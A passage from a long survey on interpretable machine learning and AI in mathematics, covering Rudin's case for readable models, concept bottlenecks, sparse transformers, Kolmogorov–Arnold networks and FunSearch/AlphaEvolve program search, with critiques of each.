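Mathematicians have proved versions of the effect for related objects. Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, credits Nina Zubrilina with a proof for a class of modular forms, which are functions closely related to elliptic curves. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) lists further proofs and proposes a description for elliptic curves ordered by the size of their coefficients. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that this description depends on unproved conjectures, and that the other families were easier because formulas exist for averaging over them. In November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) noted that nobody had yet proved an explicit formula for the waves in the original case.

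### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks deep learning contributed little to the knot result. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) counts eleven steps between choosing the invariants and proving the theorem. He finds that machine learning was used in two of them, to show that the signature was predictable and that three inputs were enough to predict it. He argues that with only a dozen inputs, a simple relation and almost three million examples, conventional statistics would have suited the problem better than a network with 200,000 weights.

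Davis didn't test an alternative, but the formula supports him. Because λ and a² + b² are always positive, the slope has the same sign as a, so plotting the signature against each measurement in turn would probably have revealed a pattern. A formula search could have gone further. The expression λa/(a² + b²) uses five operations and three symbols, so it is one of the 31 million formulas that a computer could test in half a minute in the earlier example. Even with twelve symbols there would be about 128 billion formulas, or a day and a half of searching. (Researchers later also tried small readable models, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, on the knot data.)

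Still, mathematicians had studied these invariants for decades without noticing the connection. One reason may be that a standard table of knots lists a without its sign. The network helped because nobody had to guess the form of the relation beforehand. Similarly, plain averages are enough to reveal the murmurations, but the success of a classifier gave mathematicians a reason to calculate those averages.

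Davis accepts that deep learning contributed much more to the work on permutations, where the inputs are enormous graphs. But the mathematicians also contributed more there, modelling the network on known algorithms for the polynomials and choosing which parts of the graphs to try. Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided intuition, because it only indicated which features seemed important. András Juhász, one of the knot theorists, described the reverse relationship in *Maths researchers hail breakthrough in applications of artificial intelligence* (2021), saying that machine learning is powerful when mathematical intuition guides it.

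### When systems write the proofs

In 2021 people had to write every proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. Since OpenAI didn't publish the failures, readers can infer little about how often the model succeeds from the number of manuscripts.

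Some of the manuscripts have also been checked more thoroughly than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and says the other results may contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae, outside experts found the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems.

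A proof that passes Lean may still explain nothing to a reader. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. In the terms used for surrogates, the paper had poor fidelity to the proof that Lean checked.

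The older method still has the advantage of producing short results. Natural slope fits on one line, has a geometric meaning, and helps with other questions about knots, whereas mathematicians complain that many of the new manuscripts are almost impossible to follow. The older method also needs little computing power, since each network took only hours to train on a single graphics processor. But it needs many examples that a computer can calculate, and it leaves the proof to people.

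It may keep a role in finding questions that nobody has thought to ask, as with the murmurations, though language models may be taking over part of that work too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. (FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for programs, offer another way to make mathematical discoveries.)

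The work on permutations shows this change more clearly. In 2021 the network contributed a statistical hint about which swaps mattered. In 2026 Esposito and colleagues used two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, on a closely related problem. The models suggested one formula, which the mathematicians then proved, and produced both the statement and the proof of another theorem.

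## Whether models built to be readable can match black boxes

Most of the methods described so far start with an unreadable network and try to explain or replace it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, people should train a readable model in the first place.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, relies on three premises. The first is that an explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. The second is that an explanation that doesn't always agree is sometimes wrong. At 90% agreement, it misdescribes one decision in ten. The third is that for many problems, a readable model exists that is as accurate as the black box.

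The first premise is compatible with using a network temporarily. Cranmer and colleagues needed a graph network to find their force laws, but they could discard it once they had the formulas. Rudin also accepts black boxes as a step in an investigation, for example to find out how accurate a model can be.

The second premise is strongest when the two models give the same answers for different reasons, because anyone who can run both can see where their answers differ. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, the linear model could match the scores well but give the wrong reason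 for them. But an imperfect explanation can still help people find a fault. LIME, for example, showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting".

The third premise matters most. If a black box predicted hospital deaths far better than any readable model, many doctors would reasonably use it despite the first two premises.

### Why a readable model might be among the good ones

Rudin supports the third premise with an argument about the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class that predict a dataset about equally well. For a class F, an error measure E and a small tolerance ε, it is

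{ f in F : E(f) ≤ E(best model in F) + ε }

Many different models can predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that if the set of such models is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. For example, if a complicated curve and all the curves close to it predict well, any much smoother curve among them does too.

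Noise in the outcomes helps readable models match black boxes. Suppose every defendant's true chance of another arrest is either 40% or 60%. Even a perfect model can then predict only 60% of outcomes correctly. A short rule that disagrees with the perfect model on one defendant in ten predicts 40% of those defendants' outcomes correctly instead of 60%, so its overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, to 58%. If outcomes were completely predictable, the same disagreement would lower accuracy by 10 points.

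*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that approximating an already chosen model generally loses accuracy, while fitting real, noisy outcomes does not. A network always gives the same answer for the same input, so a surrogate has to copy every detail of its behaviour to agree with it. Researchers needed large trees to match networks closely, but that is not evidence that a small tree would predict the real outcomes badly.

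Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes how noise leads indirectly to simpler models. Noise makes models do worse on new data, which leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are about equally good, and some of these are probably close to even simpler models.

The argument does not guarantee a readable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a large Rashomon set implies simpler accurate models only under certain assumptions. One is that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones. If an outcome depends on whether a string of 20 bits has an odd number of ones, no small decision tree can do this, however much noise there is. Even when a good simple model exists, it may be very hard to find. Rudin also says the effect may be weaker in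 problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in images, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

### Rule lists and scores

For new arrests, Rudin's readable alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

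(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find a rule list for data from Broward County, Florida, and prove that no other list scored better.

The list and COMPAS have similar rates of each kind of error on those data. But this doesn't show that three rules can match the best network, because COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and readable methods predicted new arrests about equally well. The short list also has the practical advantage of leaving less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at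 least one mistake.

Another program, RiskSLIM, produces point scores like those doctors use. In its model for arrest within three years, a defendant gets a point for being 18 to 24 and another for two or more prior arrests, and loses one for being 40 or over. The risks in Rudin's table follow

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so a 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points has a risk of 73%. Anyone can check the calculation, and a judge can see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores that too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

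### Additive models

A generalised additive model works out a separate contribution from each variable and adds them up:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For yes-or-no outcomes, a further step turns the sum into a probability. Each f can be a curve of any shape, and a reader can look at it on its own. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables, which are drawn as maps instead of curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds the curves from many small decision trees.

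The best-known example of why such curves are useful is a model of pneumonia patients' risk of death, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Asthma was a separate term in the model, so doctors could see the problem and correct it. Researchers had already found the pattern in the 1990s with a simpler rule-based model, and had then decided against using a more accurate neural network, in which similar patterns might have gone unnoticed.

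Rudin cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on how strongly the variables interact. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared several such models on six datasets, including these three. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better.

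| Data | Linear model | EBM, single variables | EBM with pairs | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| House prices in California (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

Even the linear model is almost as good as the best model on the diabetes data, as Rudin would expect for a noisy medical outcome. Allowing the explainable boosting machine (EBM) to use interactions between pairs of features halves its error on the bicycle rental data.

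Koike developed BAM because the EBM's maps are often so irregular that experts can't interpret them or compare them with what they already know. BAM allows only 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two variables. It is easier to read than the EBM with pairs, but its error on house prices is 27% higher. A model from a class considered readable can therefore still be hard to read, and making it easier to read can reduce its accuracy.

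Even if an additive model's curves are easy to read, they may not describe the world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models with similar accuracy can show noticeably different patterns. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set, meaning many models with similar accuracy, makes a readable model more likely to exist. But it also makes any one model in the set less likely to be the true description.

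### Recent comparisons on tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression did best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently ahead on yes-or-no outcomes. Symbolic regression did well even though the researchers had removed artificial datasets, many of which came from exact physics formulas. The study did not compare the readable models with black boxes.

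*TabArena* (2025) ranks readable models and black boxes together, using the Elo system from chess. The best EBM scored 1,292 and the leading neural network 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, the EBM would beat that network on about one dataset in six. Elo reflects how often a model wins, not by how much, so the table also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than the leading network's. The readable model is therefore less accurate on average, though not by a great deal.

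The ranking also included TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a new table with some answers filled in, it predicts the missing ones without further training. Its second version scored 1,414. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN-2.5, clearly beat well-tuned tree-based models in TabArena. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost, a standard method that combines many trees, on diabetes data (0.842 against 0.828) but did worse on eICU, a large set of intensive-care records (0.759 against 0.792).

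Pretrained models may also become partly readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of such models with a weighted average of the known answers:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The reported performance on 55 datasets is about the same as that of existing models. A doctor could now see which earlier patients determined a prediction and how much each counted, but a transformer still computes which patients are similar, and the weights don't show why.

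Averages like these can't show whether a particular hospital or court needs a black box. Rudin proposes that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. The milder rule suits the evidence better, because it would show how much accuracy a readable model loses in each case without assuming that it loses none.

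### Images: prototypes and concepts

For images, Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, or prototypes, rather than rules about pixels. To identify a sparrow, such a network finds that the bird's head resembles the head in one training photograph and its throat resembles the throat in another. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation added later. But a deep network measures the similarity, so a reader can't tell whether two heads match because of their colour, their shape or the lighting in the photographs.

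In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates named concepts in a picture of a bird, such as "blue wings" or "curved beak", and a simple second model then predicts the species from those estimates alone. People can check the concepts against the picture and correct any that are wrong. In the original design, somebody has to label the concepts in the training images.

The main weakness is leakage, where a concept's estimate carries information unrelated to the concept. An estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, so a network could give "blue wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. The second model can learn to use the difference, even though a reader would take both values to mean "blue". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball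 team in the concept "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower accuracy.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each estimate to yes or no before the second step. Some leakage can remain even then, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Other designs also give the second model information from the image that bypasses the concepts. This helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it lets the model make predictions without using them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this extra information can substantially reduce performance, so part of these models' accuracy comes from information that no concept describes.

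A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is readable. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Language models that route words through concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried concepts on a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The researchers compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. A concept module sits between the transformer and the final step, which scores every possible word. Each score is a sum of contributions, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a word's score. They can also strengthen or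 weaken a concept to change the output.

Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and conclude that it reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. Their fitted curves are weak evidence for this, because they imply that concept models would overtake ordinary ones with unlimited computing power, and because the researchers suspect that the smallest concept models did unusually badly due to an oversized concept library. All these results come from the company itself.

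The explanation also covers only the last stage of the model. About 88% of a prediction passes through the concept module, but that share includes a channel for information that no named concept captures. The module holds 4% of the weights, and the transformer that determines which concepts are present is still a black box.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the inside of the transformer readable. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one idea over many units.

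The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one while every other unit was fixed at its average value. On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a string has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

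The researchers also read a circuit to correctly predict mistakes on untested inputs, which is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. The model decides whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two open brackets should start to look like one. The model did fail on long lists in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered avoids this fault by using the start marker.

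Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for harder tasks are larger, and some units still have several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

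Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one and translated the edit, the ordinary model became much more likely to end the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

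### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, have a learned curve on every connection where an ordinary network has a single weight, and their units only add. The idea comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. On a bounded range, any continuous function of n variables can take the form

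f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and every Φ and φ is a function of one variable. The theorem promises less than it seems to, because these functions can be extremely irregular. KANs therefore use smooth curves and as many layers as they need.

The pendulum law suits this design well, since

T = 2π · exp(½ ln L − ½ ln g)

One curve turns L into ½ ln L, another turns g into −½ ln g, a unit adds them, and a third curve converts the sum into the period. To find such a structure, a researcher starts with a larger network and penalises the size of the curves during training, so that unneeded ones become flat. Pruning removes the units they lead to. The researcher then "snaps" each remaining curve to a known function by fitting

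c · h(ax + b) + d

for each h in a list of logarithms, sines, squares and so on, and keeping one that fits well. The result is a formula.

Snapping can go wrong when the data cover a narrow range. For pendulum lengths L between half a metre and two metres, a stretched and shifted square root fits the logarithm of L with an R² of about 0.99. A slightly inaccurate curve could easily snap to the wrong function, and the formula would then fail for much longer pendulums.

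Liu and colleagues claimed that small KANs can be more accurate than much larger ordinary networks, as well as easier to read. On the knot data, they reported that a KAN with about 200 parameters achieved slightly better accuracy than the original study. *KAN or MLP* (2024) tested the accuracy claim by giving both kinds of network the same number of parameters or the same amount of computing. KANs did better only at representing formulas, and ordinary networks usually did better on other tasks, including images. The KANs' advantage on formulas disappeared when the ordinary networks used the same type of flexible curve.

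Supporters of KANs still report large advantages. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that KANs have a far smaller error than multi-layer perceptrons at squaring and cubing numbers, but a single learned curve can do either task, so these tests are weak evidence of how KANs perform on harder problems. KANs are most useful as another way to search for a formula when there is reason to expect one.

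### Readable models need readable inputs

The best argument for black boxes is that a readable model needs readable inputs. Three rules can predict arrests because somebody has already reduced each person's history to an age and a number of offences. Raw images and text don't come with variables like these. An additive model of photographs would have one curve for each pixel, and the curves would be meaningless because the same pixel may show a beak in one picture and the sky in another.

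Rudin accepts that short rules about pixels make no sense and that complicated networks dominate image and language tasks. The difficulty remains when data are noisy. An X-ray may predict a patient's survival only roughly, for example, so many models may be about equally good, but they could all be unreadable if no simple function of the pixels does nearly as well.

Concept models partly answer the reply, because people can check a concept without knowing how the network recognised it. For example, anyone can see whether a bird's wings are blue. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes this further with a general-purpose model that captions each picture and a separate classifier that receives only the captions. The captioning model stays fixed while the classifier trains, so training can't teach it to encode hidden clues about the answer in its captions. But the captioning model is itself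 a large black box, and the classifier can't use anything the captions leave out.

People can check a concept only after somebody has named it. Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough to help a black box, a readable model might find and use it too. Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots is a harder case for her argument. A readable model of judges' decisions could have included "well groomed" and "heavy-faced" as inputs, but people thought of those inputs only after studying the black box.

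## Letting language models search for programs directly

Computer programs can take almost any form and still be readable, unlike rule lists, point scores and additive models, which are readable because their designers allow only one simple form. Language models write code well, so researchers can have one write candidate programs, score them automatically, show the model the best ones and repeat. This is a genetic search in which the language model makes the mutations. Researchers don't train a network on the problem, so there is no black box to interpret afterwards.

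### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. Its main test was the cap set problem. The points in this problem are all the strings of n digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as with 01, 10 and 22. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. For n = 2, the largest cap set has four points, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

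The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the short function that gives each point its priority. At the start this function gives every point the same priority. If ties go in numerical order, the program then keeps exactly the points without a 2, which makes 256 for n = 8. From there FunSearch repeats four steps:

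1. It picks two stored functions, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. The language model writes the next version.
3. A computer runs the new version and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch stores the function with its score, unless it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.

FunSearch evolves the functions in separate groups. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the groups and restarts each deleted group from the best function of a surviving one, so that one group that stops improving can't stall the whole search.

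FunSearch made about a million attempts per experiment and found a cap set of 512 points for n = 8, where the record had been 496. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. The language model, Codey, had no special training for the problem, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it didn't use much context about the problem. They describe the model as a source of varied, working code with occasional good ideas. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) also cites the huge number of attempts as a reason to doubt that the model understood the problem.

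### What the program told mathematicians

A list of 512 points proves that a cap set of that size exists, but it doesn't show how to construct it. The priority function was more helpful because it depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching positions counted from the front and from the back. This led the researchers to think in terms of reflections and simplify the code by hand into an explicit construction. The construction resembles the Hill cap, a known cap set that is the largest possible for n = 6.

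Reading the code also led to a better result in a related problem. For large n, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ points, and mathematicians want to know C. They can prove a lower bound on C by finding an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of strings with 12 positions, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code treated the positions as four groups of three, and the researchers found that rotating the three digits within any group left the whole set unchanged.

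They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. With four such groups, choosing one string settles up to 80 others, so the search is much smaller and can handle longer strings. With 24 positions, the search raised the bound to 2.2202. The set it found contains 237,984 strings, but a few lines of code generate it. *X-evolve* (2025) used the same symmetry with 27 positions and reached 2.2203.

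These gains are modest. In 100 dimensions, raising the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202 adds about 10% to the number of points. The best upper bound, 2.756, would allow more than two billion times as many.

FunSearch also found readable rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. If an item of size 40 arrives when two bins have 45 and 90 units of space left, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 5 that may never be filled. Several of the evolved rules choose the fullest bin only when the item nearly fills it, and otherwise leave more space. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while one evolved rule was 0.03% above that minimum. The researchers evolved that rule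 on problems from the same distribution, so it might do worse on others.

### AlphaEvolve and less readable code

FunSearch evolves a function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can edit whole files of several hundred lines. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

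AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The new method also works for complex numbers, and anyone can check it by algebra. The code that AlphaEvolve evolved is a program that searches for such methods, so a reader can learn from it how to search, but not why 48 multiplications are enough. After 15 mutations, the program contained several kinds of random noise, a threshold that rises and falls, and a penalty for numbers that aren't multiples of one half.

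Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They describe two ways of using it, and the choice partly determines whether people can read the result. In search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. The final object may come from a chain of specialised programs that, according to the researchers, people can't easily interpret, although they can still study the object. In generalizer mode, a single program has to solve the problem for every size, which is harder but can produce a general formula. One problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works and derived a formula for its size, and a third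 formalised the proof in Lean.

Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that for one simple problem the language model cost a few dollars. Deciding exactly what to reward apparently takes longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also sometimes performs poorly when a problem has no score that improves gradually.

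Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also reports beating both open systems on six of nine problems with equal budgets. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites another system, EvoX, from March 2026.

### Scientific equations as code

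*LLM-SR* (2024) applies the same loop to scientific laws. The language model reads a description of the variables and writes an equation skeleton, a Python function with blanks in place of the constants. For a pendulum with friction, a skeleton might be

acceleration = −p₁ · sin(angle) − p₂ · speed

An ordinary optimiser then finds the values of p₁ and p₂ that best fit the data, and the remaining error is the skeleton's score. Because the language model can draw on scientific knowledge, it can immediately try a sine and a friction term when told that one variable is an angle and another a speed. A random search would find these terms only by chance.

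According to *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a related method called LaSR has a language model describe in words what successful formulas have in common, then uses these descriptions to guide a search that includes PySR. SGA, another related method, has a language model propose laws and uses physical simulations to fit their constants.

A language model's knowledge makes success hard to interpret. If the description mentions a pendulum's period, length and gravity, a model could write T = 2π√(L/g) without looking at the data. *LLM-SRBench* therefore provides 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science that are harder to answer from memory. In 111 of them, the benchmark's developers took a known equation and solved it for a different variable. For the pendulum, such a problem would ask for gravity:

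g = 4π²L/T²

The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented but plausible ones. These are the better test, because a model that has memorized the pendulum law can still solve it for g, but it can't have memorized a newly invented term.

The best system found the exact equation in about 31% of cases. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and a Llama model with eight billion weights. These are all far weaker than the language models of 2026, so the score is a poor guide to what such methods can do now. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that equation discovery by language models "remains far from solved", but its evidence comes partly from the same benchmark.

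### Evolved models of human and animal choice

Psychologists often study learning with tasks in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards change. Researchers write short models of how the subject learns, but neural networks usually predict the choices better. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch to evolve such models for three species, and the evolved programs beat the best handmade model for each. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work on rats, found that a simple neural network still predicted significantly better than the evolved programs.

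Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most of this gap with AlphaEvolve, using five datasets on humans, monkeys, rats and flies. Each program takes the previous choice and reward, along with its own memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice. The search first rewards only good predictions, then rewards simplicity while rejecting any program whose predictions fall below a set standard. They measured complexity by counting a program's variables and operations and using those counts to estimate how much effort it takes to understand.

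| Program | Estimated effort to understand it, compared with the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 100% | Overwhelmingly long and repetitive |
| Simplified, high floor | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| Simplified, medium floor | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Simplified, low floor | 10% | Easily understandable |

The programs with the low floor were even simpler than the handmade models, and 54 of the 58 evolved programs predicted significantly better than those models.

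The best-fitting programs predicted about as well as recurrent neural networks on average, but the results varied by species. The score is roughly the probability that a model gives to the choice the player made. The programs led by 1.0 percentage points on the monkeys and trailed by 0.9 points on the humans. On the monkeys, the networks did worse than even the handmade model, probably because they had too little data. Only the long, barely readable programs matched the networks, and the readable ones were somewhat less accurate.

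The simpler programs did suggest new ideas. In the human task, players chose among four options and received between 1 and 100 points each time. Standard models move an option's value part of the way towards each new reward, so a high reward two choices ago still makes the player more likely to repeat that option. In the evolved programs, the new reward replaces the old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. Suppose a player gets 80 points and then 30 from the same option. The option is now worth 30, and the earlier 80 has only raised the average that the other options drift towards. A high older reward should therefore make the player more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it. The pattern is evidence against the standard model, but it doesn't prove that people's memory works as it does in the program.

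The researchers at first misread this part of the code as the standard gradual rule. When they later removed parts of the program automatically, they found that plain replacement worked just as well. Even a short program with familiar variable names can therefore mislead its readers.

Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models*, also report that generated models rival or outperform the best published ones on several kinds of task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers usually make.

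### How the approach compares with distillation

Direct search requires an automatic scorer. For example, a computer can quickly count the points in a cap set. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. Distillation also needs a score, but it can use fidelity to the trained network, which is easy to measure for any input.

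Language models make it much easier to use prior knowledge. In the experiments on graph networks, researchers had to build physics into the architecture, whereas a language model can use knowledge written in the prompt. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues got better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested a type of learning model. The same knowledge may also steer the search towards already popular ideas.

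Searching with a language model also brings the risk of memorised answers. Unlike a network trained only on measurements of one system, a language model can recite a formula from a textbook. Testing it on held-out data doesn't reveal this, because a remembered formula will fit those data too. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that any language model trained after the FunSearch article may have seen the program for the 512-point cap set. The best protection is a result that nobody had before, as that cap set was when FunSearch found it. Rmus and colleagues instead ran a control experiment for contamination.

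Distillation also has the advantage in perception. Nobody knows a short program that recognises a face from pixels, and a language model can't be expected to write one by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with an image classifier, but the code AlphaEvolve edits only describes a neural network's layers and how to train it. What the network learns about images would still be in its trained weights.

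### The language model is still a black box

When the search ends, people can discard the language model and keep the program. The 512 points form a cap set regardless of what produced the code. But the program describes the problem, not the language model, so its fidelity to the model can't be measured. Nor can it show what the model has learned or why it produced one change rather than another. People who want to understand a particular network still need methods that examine it.

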